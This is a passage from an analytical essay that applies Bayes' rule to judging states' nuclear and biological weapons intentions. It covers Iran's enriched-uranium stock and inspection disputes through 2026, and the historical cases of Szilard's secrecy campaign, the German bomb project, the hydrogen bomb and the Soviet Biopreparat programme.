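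A state with a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent almost always has an enrichment plant, so multiplying the two ratios together to get 89 per cent would largely count the plant twice.

The same rule applies when a state has no enrichment plant. With the same figures, 40 per cent of states that want a bomb would have no plant, against 80 per cent of the others, so finding no plant halves the odds that a state wants a bomb and lowers the probability from 10 per cent to about 5. A government that thinks others should be reassured when a country does without enrichment has to accept that they may worry when a country enriches.

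People who agree on the ratio can still disagree about the state, because they begin from different places.

| Probability beforehand | After a low-enrichment plant (ratio 3) | After a large 60% stock (ratio 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 34% |
| 10% | 25% | 74% |
| 40% | 67% | 94% |

This is why a plant in the Netherlands causes little alarm, while the same kind of plant in Iran causes a great deal. Iranian officials call that a double standard. They may be right if the initial suspicion rests on prejudice, but drawing different conclusions from the same kind of plant is not inconsistent in itself.

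### What states with the capability went on to do

Political scientists use the term "nuclear latency" for the capacity to make bomb material without having a bomb. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that had developed this capacity at some point between 1939 and 2012. Only 10 of them went on to acquire nuclear weapons.

A nuclear capability such as an enrichment plant does not prove that a state intends to build a bomb, but it is evidence. Of about 190 states, all 10 that acquired nuclear weapons had the capability, compared with 21 of the other 180, or 12 per cent. States that acquired weapons were therefore about 8.6 times as likely to have had the capability as states that did not. Learning this about a state raises the chance that it ends up with a bomb from 5 per cent to 32 per cent.

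The ratio is less reliable than it looks, because most of those 180 countries could not have afforded an enrichment plant, whatever their intentions. If one compares the 10 only with, say, 50 countries rich enough to build one, the ratio falls to 2.4. The chance that a latent state acquires weapons is still 32 per cent, but the capability now accounts for less of it and wealth for more. Acquiring weapons is also different from wanting them, since some latent states may have wanted a bomb and given up. The early nuclear powers built their plants to make bombs, so their example is weak evidence about a country that builds a plant for a power programme today.

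Outsiders seem to care as much about secrecy as about the equipment itself. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, used data on diplomatic events to compare how the United States treated latent states. It made more cooperative overtures to countries with openly declared laboratory-scale plants, but fewer to countries that tried to keep their laboratory-scale or larger pilot plants secret. This is a correlation, and America's friends may have had less to hide from it. But the pattern makes sense, since a government that wants only electricity usually has less reason to hide a plant.

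### How intelligence agencies misjudge intentions

The starting probability, or prior, often comes from intelligence agencies, which have sometimes got it badly wrong. In October 2002 American agencies concluded that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but the allies found no such weapons after the invasion. According to a 2007 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, the agencies erred because analysts assumed Iraq's intentions and then interpreted its capabilities to match. In terms of Bayes' rule, the analysts let the prior set the likelihood ratio, and so counted the same belief twice.

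Iraq may not be typical. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares how American, British and West German agencies assessed the nuclear programmes of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. The agencies did not habitually exaggerate the danger, except where they expected an arms race. A government's attitude to non-proliferation agreements gave essential clues to its aims, but more information about intentions did not in itself make the assessments more accurate.

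British assessments of India show how hard it was to judge a state's intentions from its nuclear programme. In 1969 the Joint Intelligence Committee thought it unlikely that India would start a weapons programme within five years unless it expected a large Chinese attack, and promised ministers six months' warning of an atmospheric test. In December 1973 the committee came closer, writing that India might develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, which would also enable it to make military ones. India set off its first nuclear explosion five months later and called it peaceful.

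According to the same study, India decided on an arsenal only in 1989. For the fifteen years before that, analysts asking whether India wanted a bomb may have been asking about something the Indian government itself had not decided. Two countries are a small sample, and they were chosen because their programmes were ambiguous, but ambiguous programmes are the ones that outsiders argue about.

### Treaties that test purpose by quantity

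Diplomats have also had to write rules that separate peaceful from military uses in other fields. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins only when they are "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A vaccine laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax, but a government that holds tonnes of it breaches the ban even if it claims peaceful intentions.

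The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted use and the types and quantities are consistent with that use. A cosmetics company could therefore hold thiodiglycol, a solvent that is also an ingredient of mustard gas, but only in roughly the amount it would need to make cosmetics.

Both tests rely on evidence that is much more likely if the owner wants weapons than if its aims are peaceful, such as a quantity far beyond any peaceful need. They work less well for things like germs, because a small amount can quickly multiply into a large one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such test. It does not limit how much uranium a country may enrich, or to what level, as long as the material stays under safeguards, so the argument over Iran centred on what its stockpile was for.

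### Iran before the strikes

American suspicions about Iran's nuclear intentions are older than the Islamic Republic. In 1974, when the shah was a close ally and the United States was helping with his civilian nuclear programme, American intelligence agencies wrote that they had "no doubt" Iran would pursue nuclear weapons if he was still alive in the mid-1980s and other countries, particularly India, had done so. *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013), a case study for the CIA, covers what followed.

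In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran's agreement with the IAEA at the time required it to disclose a new plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material, so the secrecy alone did not show that Iran had broken the agreement. But inspectors then found that Iran had failed to report material and processing that it did have to declare. By November 2004 the IAEA was describing a "pattern of concealment".

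In 2005 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. They were about to repeat that judgment in 2007 when they received new information, and they spent months checking whether it was Iranian disinformation. That November they concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003.

In 2007, US intelligence agencies reported that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program" in 2003. President George W. Bush called the wording "eye-popping", and many people took it to mean that the danger had passed. But the agencies had defined the program as weapon design and secret work on uranium, and a footnote excluded the declared enrichment that the UN was trying to stop. Iran was continuing that enrichment openly, and it was harder than the work Iran had stopped. The agencies also judged, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran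 was at least keeping the option of a bomb open. Treverton criticises their published summary for not explaining that the supply of bomb material, not weapon design, would determine how fast Iran could get a bomb.

The agencies kept to this judgement for years. They reported that as of 26 September 2024 Iran was not building a weapon but had taken steps that "better position it to produce one, if it so chooses", according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*. In 2025 they again judged that Iran was not building a weapon.

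By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at 25 kilograms each. Enriching all of it to 93 per cent would take about 1,500 separative work units, around 1 per cent of the work needed to fuel a large power reactor for a year. About thirty modern Western centrifuges could do that in a year, though Iran might need more machines.

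### Peaceful use, hedging or a decision to build

A stock of this kind has at least three possible explanations. Iran may want only peaceful uses. It may be hedging, keeping the option of a bomb open without having decided to build one. Or its leaders may have decided to build a bomb.

The amount of highly enriched uranium Iran holds is hard to explain by peaceful use. Some research reactors elsewhere have used highly enriched fuel, but Iran's power station at Bushehr does not need it. A government that never wanted a bomb might still have built up the stock to trade for the lifting of sanctions, and the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, does treat it as a matter for negotiation. JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile* also quotes an interview in which he says that Iran will use it "according to our needs", but does not explain what needs it could meet.

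Hedging explains both the stock and the lack of any detected work on a weapon. States also have a motive to hedge, since Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that other states were less likely to threaten or attack countries with nuclear latency. If Iran was hedging for that reason, it did not prevent the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025.

President Trump preferred the third explanation, or something close to it. He justified the war that began in February 2026 by citing an "imminent threat" and said Iran had been weeks from a bomb. The IAEA and most observers did not support this, according to NDTV's *'Iran Wasn't Restarting Nuclear Program': US Intel Chief Contradicts Trump*. American agencies had estimated that Iran needed three to six months to build a bomb before the strikes of June 2025, sources told Reuters (*US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s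 nuclear programme, sources say*, The Straits Times). That was an estimate of how long a bomb would take if Iran's leaders ordered one, and it did not show that they had.

Bayes' rule works for all three explanations at once. It multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of the evidence if that explanation is true, then scales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The starting probabilities and chances below are invented.

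| | Peaceful use | Hedging | Decision to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of a large declared stock at 60% | 2% | 40% | 50% |
| Probability given the stock | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| Chance that agencies detect no weapon work | 100% | 90% | 30% |
| **Probability given both** | **9%** | **80%** | **11%** |

Iran's stock of enriched uranium is 25 times as likely under a decision to build a bomb as under peaceful use, but only 1.25 times as likely as under hedging. It is therefore strong evidence against peaceful use, but barely helps distinguish hedging from a decision to build. Once we also account for the lack of detected weapon work, the probability of a decision to build returns to about its starting value. The evidence supports the critics' claim that the stock looks nothing like that of a power programme, as well as the defenders' claim that no one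 has shown Iran was building a bomb.

The result depends on how well the agencies can detect weapon work. They took four years to learn of the 2003 halt, and were not sure they would quickly notice a restart. If a builder had a 70 per cent chance of escaping detection instead of 30, the probability of a decision to build would double to 23 per cent. Finding something would not always settle the question either. Levite (2014), a former deputy head of Israel's atomic energy commission who had no reason to be generous to Iran, points out in *Criteria for the Assessment of Undeclared Nuclear Weapons Development* that many activities essential to a bomb have other possible explanations, including conventional weapons, science and military uses of nuclear energy other than bombs.

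### What the attacks did to the evidence

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A truce in April ended the heavy fighting.

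The director of national intelligence, Gabbard (2026), told senators in written testimony in March 2026 that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort since to rebuild it. She left this out of her spoken remarks and, when a senator pressed her, said she had been short of time. The Reuters sources said the 2025 strikes had lengthened the time Iran needed for a bomb to between nine months and a year, and that the second war had barely changed it. The uranium stock had apparently survived, or at least nobody could show that it had been destroyed.

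Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites ever since. In a report circulated on 13 November 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi wrote that the agency could not verify the 440.9 kilograms or about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". It also did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June that year, the day the bombing started, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

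Grossi was reporting that his inspectors no longer knew whether Iran had diverted uranium, though his sentence is easy to misread as an accusation. Before the strikes, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily and would probably have noticed missing uranium, so each month without a report of missing uranium was evidence that Iran had diverted none. Without inspections, a month with no such report is about equally likely whether or not Iran is diverting uranium, so it is almost no evidence either way. That is a reason for worry, but it doesn't show that Iran has diverted any.

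Refusing to admit inspectors is evidence, and some people think it is decisive. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (early December 2026) argued that every day of obstruction "only confirms that the regime has plenty left to hide". In peacetime that would be a strong argument. Suppose 60 per cent of builders would shut inspectors out, against 10 per cent of hedgers and 2 per cent of states with peaceful aims. Those rates would raise the probability of a decision to build in the last row of the table from 11 per cent to 45 per cent.

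But a state under threat of bombing has another reason to hide its uranium. Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not resume while Trump was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear sites again, and it fears that what inspectors learn will help choose the targets. If 90 per cent of builders, 80 per cent of hedgers and 50 per cent of peaceful states would refuse inspections under such a threat, the refusal raises the probability of a decision to build only to 13 per cent. The threat of bombing is also a reason to bury the plants. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, says in JNS's *Iran* that the country buried them for protection and not concealment, and a state that had been bombed twice would want the protection whatever its aims.

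Iran's excuse of self-defence explains some of its conduct better than the rest. On 29 November Eslami said that the IAEA could not demand access until it condemned the attacks. A condemnation would not make the sites safer from bombs, so this condition looks more like bargaining than self-defence.

The attacks may also have changed Iran's intentions. The evidence of restraint from 2003 to 2025 concerns decisions made under Khamenei, who is now dead. Iranian officials attributed to him a religious ruling against weapons of mass destruction. His successors might conclude that only a bomb would have prevented the attacks, or that trying to build one would bring more of them. The agencies attributed the halt of 2003 to international pressure, while Henry Kissinger thought the invasion of neighbouring Iraq was a more likely cause. On either account, Iran's leaders halted the work in response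 to what other countries did, so other countries' actions could also lead them to resume it. When asked in November 2026 about calls to change Iran's nuclear doctrine, Araghchi replied that "for now" it had not changed.

### Judging violations instead of motives

Acton (2009), in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading*, argues that it would be better to ask whether a state has broken non-proliferation rules than to try to establish its motives. He observes that the IAEA attaches importance to a state's intentions although its investigators do not and cannot assess them. As a result, he says, discussions about enforcement become arguments over ambiguous activities that nobody can resolve, which makes decisive action less likely and the rules less credible.

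In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and sites, but that there was "no evidence" linking these activities to a weapons programme. Governments could quote the same report to justify either acting or waiting. The finding about declarations was sound, but the one about purpose was misleading, because American agencies later concluded that Iran had had a weapons programme until about that time.

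The IAEA's board can also act on violations while its members disagree about motives. In June 2025 it found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material at several sites. A year later it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand a full account of Iran's uranium (Cakirtekin, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks*). In September 2026 it referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran replies that it is not legally required to submit to full monitoring while under threat of attack.

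Acton's approach has a gap where the rules are loose. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent under inspection did not by itself break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a patient state that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb could get very close to one without a violation. A "types and quantities" test for uranium would narrow that gap. But even a clear violation doesn't settle how strong the response should be, so a government choosing between a sanction and a war still has to estimate what the other side intends.

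### What would settle the case

Inspectors would learn most by checking whether the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium are still there. They would have to weigh and measure the material, allowing for what the bombing may have destroyed or buried. Their measurements would need to be accurate, because about 42 kilograms, less than a tenth of the total, contain enough uranium-235 for a bomb. They would also have to find and enter the plant at Isfahan, because the uranium needs so little further enrichment that a small site could finish the work.

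If some of Iran's enriched uranium were missing and Iran could not account for it, that would be strong evidence that it had decided to build a weapon. An intact stock would be evidence against that decision, but not against hedging, because a state that only wanted to keep the option of building a weapon would also keep its stock intact.

To distinguish hedging from peaceful use, other governments could ask Iran to dilute the uranium. Mixed with natural uranium, it would make about 6 tonnes of reactor fuel at 5 per cent, nearly a third of what a large power reactor takes in each year. Iran could keep all the uranium, so this would not cross Araghchi's red line against sending the material abroad. But turning it back into bomb material would take about twelve times as much enrichment work as the present stock needs. Dilution would therefore remove most of the advantage the stock gives a government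 seeking a bomb quickly, while taking very little from one that wanted electricity. A refusal would still be ambiguous while the war remains unsettled, since Iran may want to keep the stock to bargain with.

Inspectors cannot establish what Iran's leaders will want in five years. The two sides signed a preliminary deal in June 2026, and Grossi said then that Iran's pledge not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). By November, talks on limiting the programme had still not begun. If they do, inspectors will need access for as long as Iran can enrich uranium, because a state that has kept open the option of a weapon can decide to build one without moving any centrifuges.

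## Whether one side's restraint changes what its rival does

A state that has kept open the option of building a weapon may decide whether to build it based on what its rivals do. People who make the competition argument usually overlook this and assume that the rival's programme is settled, so that anyone who holds back gives up the weapon and gains nothing.

Whether that is right depends on two probabilities. Let q_r be the chance that the rival refrains if one side refrains, and q_b the chance that it refrains if that side builds. With the Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier, refraining has an expected payoff of 4q_r and building has one of 2 + q_b. If the side's choice does not affect the rival's, the two probabilities are equal and the threshold is two thirds, as before. But if the rival is certain to build in response to a programme, q_b is zero, and refraining is better whenever q_r exceeds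 one half. The same threshold then applies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where building is otherwise always better. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether rivals respond, and the history of nuclear and biological weapons offers some evidence.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard had thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933. When he learned in January 1939 that uranium nuclei could split, he saw that splitting them might release enough neutrons to make a bomb possible. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to continue their research but stop publishing it, so that Germany would not learn the results.

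*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" He considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10 per cent. As Szilard remembered it, Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. In March Fermi gave way to a majority of his colleagues, and the Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers.

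On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact among laboratories to withhold their results. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he feared that his group would lose funding for nuclear power research if others published first. He also found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia. And the secret seemed to be out already, because an American press release had wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with a discovery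 that the French had just published.

Joliot-Curie applied the competition argument to publication, but its central premise was false at the time, because Columbia was holding back its papers and the Washington laboratory had promised to do the same. After he refused to withhold his results, Columbia released its own, and in April his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Weart credits the French results with setting off official research in Britain and Germany. Silence might only have delayed that research, however. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction independently within about a week of learning about fission.

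Szilard had more success in 1940, when he withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one predicting that a reactor would make a new bomb material, later named plutonium. Columbia also kept secret Fermi's measurement of how weakly carbon absorbs neutrons, though Fermi lost his temper when secrecy was suggested. In June two Berkeley physicists published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a committee that screened American papers on fission.

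The journals complied even though Breit had no government behind him. He promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates, which removed one of Joliot-Curie's main worries. The fall of France removed much of the remaining opposition. Scientists who had refused to withhold papers alone, or had doubted that others would, now withheld them together.

### Whether the graphite secret mattered

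Fermi's measurement mattered because a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The Americans used graphite, a form of carbon. Germany chose heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and was extremely scarce. The usual explanation for Germany's choice, repeated in *Piles of piles* (2020), is that the physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded in January 1941 that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Weart thought publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

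Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give reasons to doubt this. They compare absorption cross-sections, measured in millibarns, where a lower figure means that the material absorbs fewer neutrons. A German theorist had calculated that a chain reaction was possible only with a moderator below 7.8 millibarns. Bothe measured 9.2 for the purest graphite German industry made in quantity. After subtracting his estimate for impurities, he got 7.5, give or take 1, for carbon itself. The correct value for pure carbon is about 3.2.

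Bothe's result was therefore largely right for the graphite he could get, though wrong for pure carbon. Modern data give his sample an absorption cross-section of 7.7 millibarns, mainly because it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. A reactor built from it would have been impractically large. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. In a February 1942 review, the German army acknowledged the impurities but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans solved the problem with unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and hotter furnaces. Germany had received no American coke since January 1940 and needed what coke it had for steel.

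Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist, had already predicted Fermi's secret value of 3.0 millibarns. Publishing it would have given German physicists another reason to suspect Bothe's subtraction, and perhaps more time to look for purer material, but they would still have lacked the coke. The result also might have gone unread. According to Ord, Soviet physicists published graphite's properties in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the information apparently went unnoticed in countries that could have used it.

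In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace judged that Szilard's campaign probably slowed the German project in expectation but may not have made much difference, since the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons (MIRI's *New report* (2015)). Hatz describes Ord as more sceptical, because Soviet spies got past even the Manhattan Project's much stricter security. Ord credits Szilard with stopping important papers, including Turner's, but German scientists had the idea of a plutonium bomb by July 1940 anyway.

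Secrecy also drew attention to the American project. When well-known physicists stopped appearing in the journals, Soviet scientists concluded that America must be working on a bomb. Kant holds that the Germans drew the same conclusion, and questions whether the silence did any good. If so, the Germans seem to have learned little else. According to *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), German scientists who were secretly recorded after their capture seem to have recalled no specific intelligence about the project. Silence could not reassure anyone, because an outsider could not easily tell a physicist who had stopped working on fission from one who was working on it in secret.

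### The race with Germany

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence from Germany. He assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew and had started earlier.

They did know much of it, but their government had drawn the opposite conclusion. In December 1941, with the German army in trouble outside Moscow, the army's weapons office decided to focus on projects that would produce results within about nine months. The office withdrew from the uranium project in early 1942. That June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, met the scientists and concluded that no bomb would be ready during the war. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (2023) puts the workforce at under a hundred, spread over 22 institutes, and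 the whole project's cost at about $2 million. According to Ord, the American programme cost $1.83 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

Historians disagree about the motives of the German scientists. *The Peculiarities* contends that they deliberately avoided progress, even on a reactor, so that the regime would not become interested in a bomb. According to Gottstein's *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (2016), Heisenberg thought a bomb was possible in principle but impracticable in wartime, and was relieved to escape a moral decision. Kant attributes the outcome of 1942 mostly to political, military and economic circumstances rather than moral scruple. His explanation is simpler, since the army's deadline and the shortage of materials were enough to rule out a bomb. But if the scientists did hold back on purpose, their restraint had no effect on the Americans,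 who could not see it and were speeding up their own work because they feared the Germans.

On any of these accounts, American conduct had little effect on the German decision. Germany would probably have gone without a bomb whatever the United States did, so both q_r and q_b were high. It was reasonable in 1940 to assume that the adversary would build anyway, but that assumption was false by the summer of 1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production.

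By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no full-scale bomb project. It could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and it saw no industrial effort on the necessary scale. General Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while definite possibilities remained on the other side. Some illustrative numbers help explain his caution. Suppose he began with even odds that Germany had such a project, and suppose British intelligence would miss one in ten. Finding nothing would then lower the probability to about 9 per cent. If facing a German bomb unarmed has a payoff of −100 in the Stag Hunt, a government should keep building until the probability is below 1 per cent.

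Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies into Europe to seize German documents, equipment and physicists. In November 1944 the team found papers at Strasbourg that convinced its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him later calling the papers irrefutable evidence of this. Groves was apparently not fully satisfied until the spring of 1945, when the Allies held the German scientists and materials.

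By then the project no longer depended on the German threat. In June 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States "had been" in a serious race with Germany. A year earlier, the president's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, had told Roosevelt that the emphasis of the work would change if the target were Japan. The war with Japan gave officials a reason to finish a weapon after they had already spent most of the money on it. Few scientists left, as Rotblat did, when the original reason no longer applied.

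Ord is surprised that the Allies seem to have spied so little on the German project. More spying might not have stopped the American project, but it would have cost very little by comparison, and Roosevelt could have learned much sooner that he was not in a race.

### The hydrogen bomb after 1950

The hydrogen bomb is a harder case for advocates of restraint, because this time the rival, the Soviet Union, was working on one too. Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, still argued that the United States could safely have waited.

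York based his case on the dates of the tests. The United States exploded a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 400 kilotons that drew part of its energy from fusion, but its design could not be scaled up to many megatons. The Soviet Union first tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb, which can be scaled up that far, in November 1955. York argued that if the United States had started only after the August 1953 test, it would have had a hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union, or soon after.

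A rough check supports him. The Americans took 33 months to get from Truman's decision to their 1952 test. If they had started in August 1953 and taken as long, they would have tested in May 1956, six months after the Soviet test of November 1955. But they took only 20 months from the design breakthrough of March 1951, and at that pace they would have tested in April 1955, seven months before the Soviets. Meanwhile the United States would have had a large stock of atomic bombs, including a fission design that it tested at 500 kilotons in 1952, so being six months behind would hardly have left it defenceless.

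Andrei Sakharov, who helped design both Soviet bombs, was much less hopeful about restraint. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his circle would have taken an American decision to suspend work as either a cunning trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have gone ahead in both cases, to avoid the trap or exploit the mistake. Sakharov was a young physicist at the time, not one of Stalin's advisers, so this is an informed judgement rather than a report of what Stalin said. It agrees with Gromyko's view that Stalin would not have given up the atomic bomb in 1946.

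York and Sakharov can both be right. Sakharov's testimony is about whether the Soviet Union would have matched American restraint, while York's argument depends only on whether the United States could have survived building the hydrogen bomb after the Soviet Union did. If both are right, Truman could have waited without much danger, but he should not have expected Stalin to wait too.

Documents released since the end of the Cold War support Sakharov on timing. The Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, more than a year and a half before Truman's announcement. Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence an account of American ideas for the weapon that spring. But on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman spoke, Soviet leaders ordered the development of specific hydrogen bombs and set deadlines. They might have given the order anyway, but the timing suggests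 that the announcement at least added urgency.

Espionage helped the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme less than it had helped the atomic one. Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946, and the main design he described did not work. The Soviet bomb of 1953 used a different idea, from Sakharov, and Soviet physicists appear to have found the two-stage design largely by themselves in 1954. By then they knew from American tests that bombs of many megatons were possible. Ord stresses how valuable such knowledge had been in 1945, when Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb was feasible and the Soviet government immediately expanded its programme. If the American tests had a similar effect, American restraint would have slowed the Soviet hydrogen bomb even though Stalin did not want to match that restraint, and York's estimate of the risk is if anything too high.

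### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States, ordered the stockpile destroyed and limited further research to defence. His advisers saw little military use for weapons that were slow and unpredictable, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also hoped that renunciation would discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The Soviet Union was among its sponsors, but the treaty did not provide for routine inspections.

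Soviet leaders then expanded their own programme. In 1973 and 1974 they set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that developed weapons alongside the military laboratories. Over the next fifteen years the programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax and on producing smallpox by the tonne. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's scale only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

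Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. Sakharov thought Stalin would have interpreted a halt to the hydrogen bomb the same way. American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the FBI used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of secret American work. It is hard to tell how far anyone in Moscow relied on these reports, and people who broke a treaty have an obvious motive to say they thought others were breaking it too.

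The Soviet programme had other causes too. It dated from the 1920s, so Nixon did not provoke it, and there is no evidence that a continuing American programme would have persuaded Moscow to close it. Soviet biologists also saw military money as a chance to catch up in genetic engineering. The convention gave Soviet leaders an opportunity, because they could expect to be the only great power with a large arsenal and faced no inspectors.

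The United States lost little military security when Nixon renounced biological weapons, since its nuclear deterrent did not depend on them. Most other countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention and few are known to have broken it, though Iraq and South Africa both ran secret programmes after signing. That record is only weak evidence that Nixon's example worked, because most of these countries had never wanted biological weapons.

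### Judging a new case

A rival's promises prove little, so it is better to start with its record. If its orders and budgets rise after its opponent's announcements and level off when the opponent pauses, its programme is at least partly a response. The Soviet decree of February 1950 is minor evidence of this kind. If a programme began earlier and grew during the opponent's restraint, as Biopreparat did, that suggests it was not a response. The best evidence, such as cabinet papers and defectors' testimony, usually becomes available only decades later, so a government will often have to rely on what it can observe from outside.

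A country can often observe what its rival lacks. Germany was short of time, pure coke and heavy water, and an atomic bomb needed factories too big to hide easily. When shortages like these determine what the rival does, the other side loses nothing by holding back, but its restraint has no effect on the rival.

When a rival could build the technology itself, its response depends largely on whether it can verify the other side's restraint. American journals kept up their joint restraint in 1940 because one committee saw every paper and could tell who was cooperating. Soviet officials had no comparable way to check that the United States had closed its biological weapons programme, so those who suspected a trick could go on suspecting one. Inspections would have addressed that suspicion and made the treaty harder to exploit, but they would not have changed the mind of a leader who wanted the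 weapon for its own sake.

Even a government that expects no restraint from its rival can consider whether it is safe to wait. It needs to estimate how much warning it would have of a rival's weapon, how long it would take to catch up, and whether its existing forces could protect it during any gap. In York's case, the warning was 27 months and catching up took 20 to 33 months, so atomic bombs had to cover a gap of six months at most. Britain in 1940 could not count on such warning and had no atomic bombs to rely on.

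These estimates go out of date, so a government that builds a technology because of a rival needs to decide what evidence would make it stop. Groves wanted every sign of German interest explained away before stopping. Hardly any intelligence could have met that standard before Germany surrendered.

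## Whether peaceful and military uses can be kept apart

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments give uranium and bomb material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and use it for medicine, farming and, above all, electricity in countries short of power. Eisenhower said the weapon had to be taken from soldiers and given to people who could "adapt it to the arts of peace".

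In the speech, usually called Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower dropped the main idea of 1946, that an international body should own the dangerous plants. In 1954 Congress allowed the United States to share reactors and fuel with countries that promised not to use them for weapons, and the IAEA opened in 1957. The agency never held the large stocks of nuclear material Eisenhower had described. It promoted nuclear energy and inspected nuclear facilities, and countries received assistance in return for accepting safeguards.

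American officials disagreed in the 1950s about where peaceful nuclear technology would lead. In a 1955 memo quoted by Vaynman and Volpe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Gerard Smith of the State Department warned that many countries would be able to make large quantities of material equally useful for peace or war, which he called "not a pleasant prospect". A more optimistic National Security Council report of 1957 predicted that American leadership in peaceful technology would make other countries readier to accept safeguards. The political scientist Nicholas Miller cites that report in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) and largely agrees with it.

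### India's explosion of 1974

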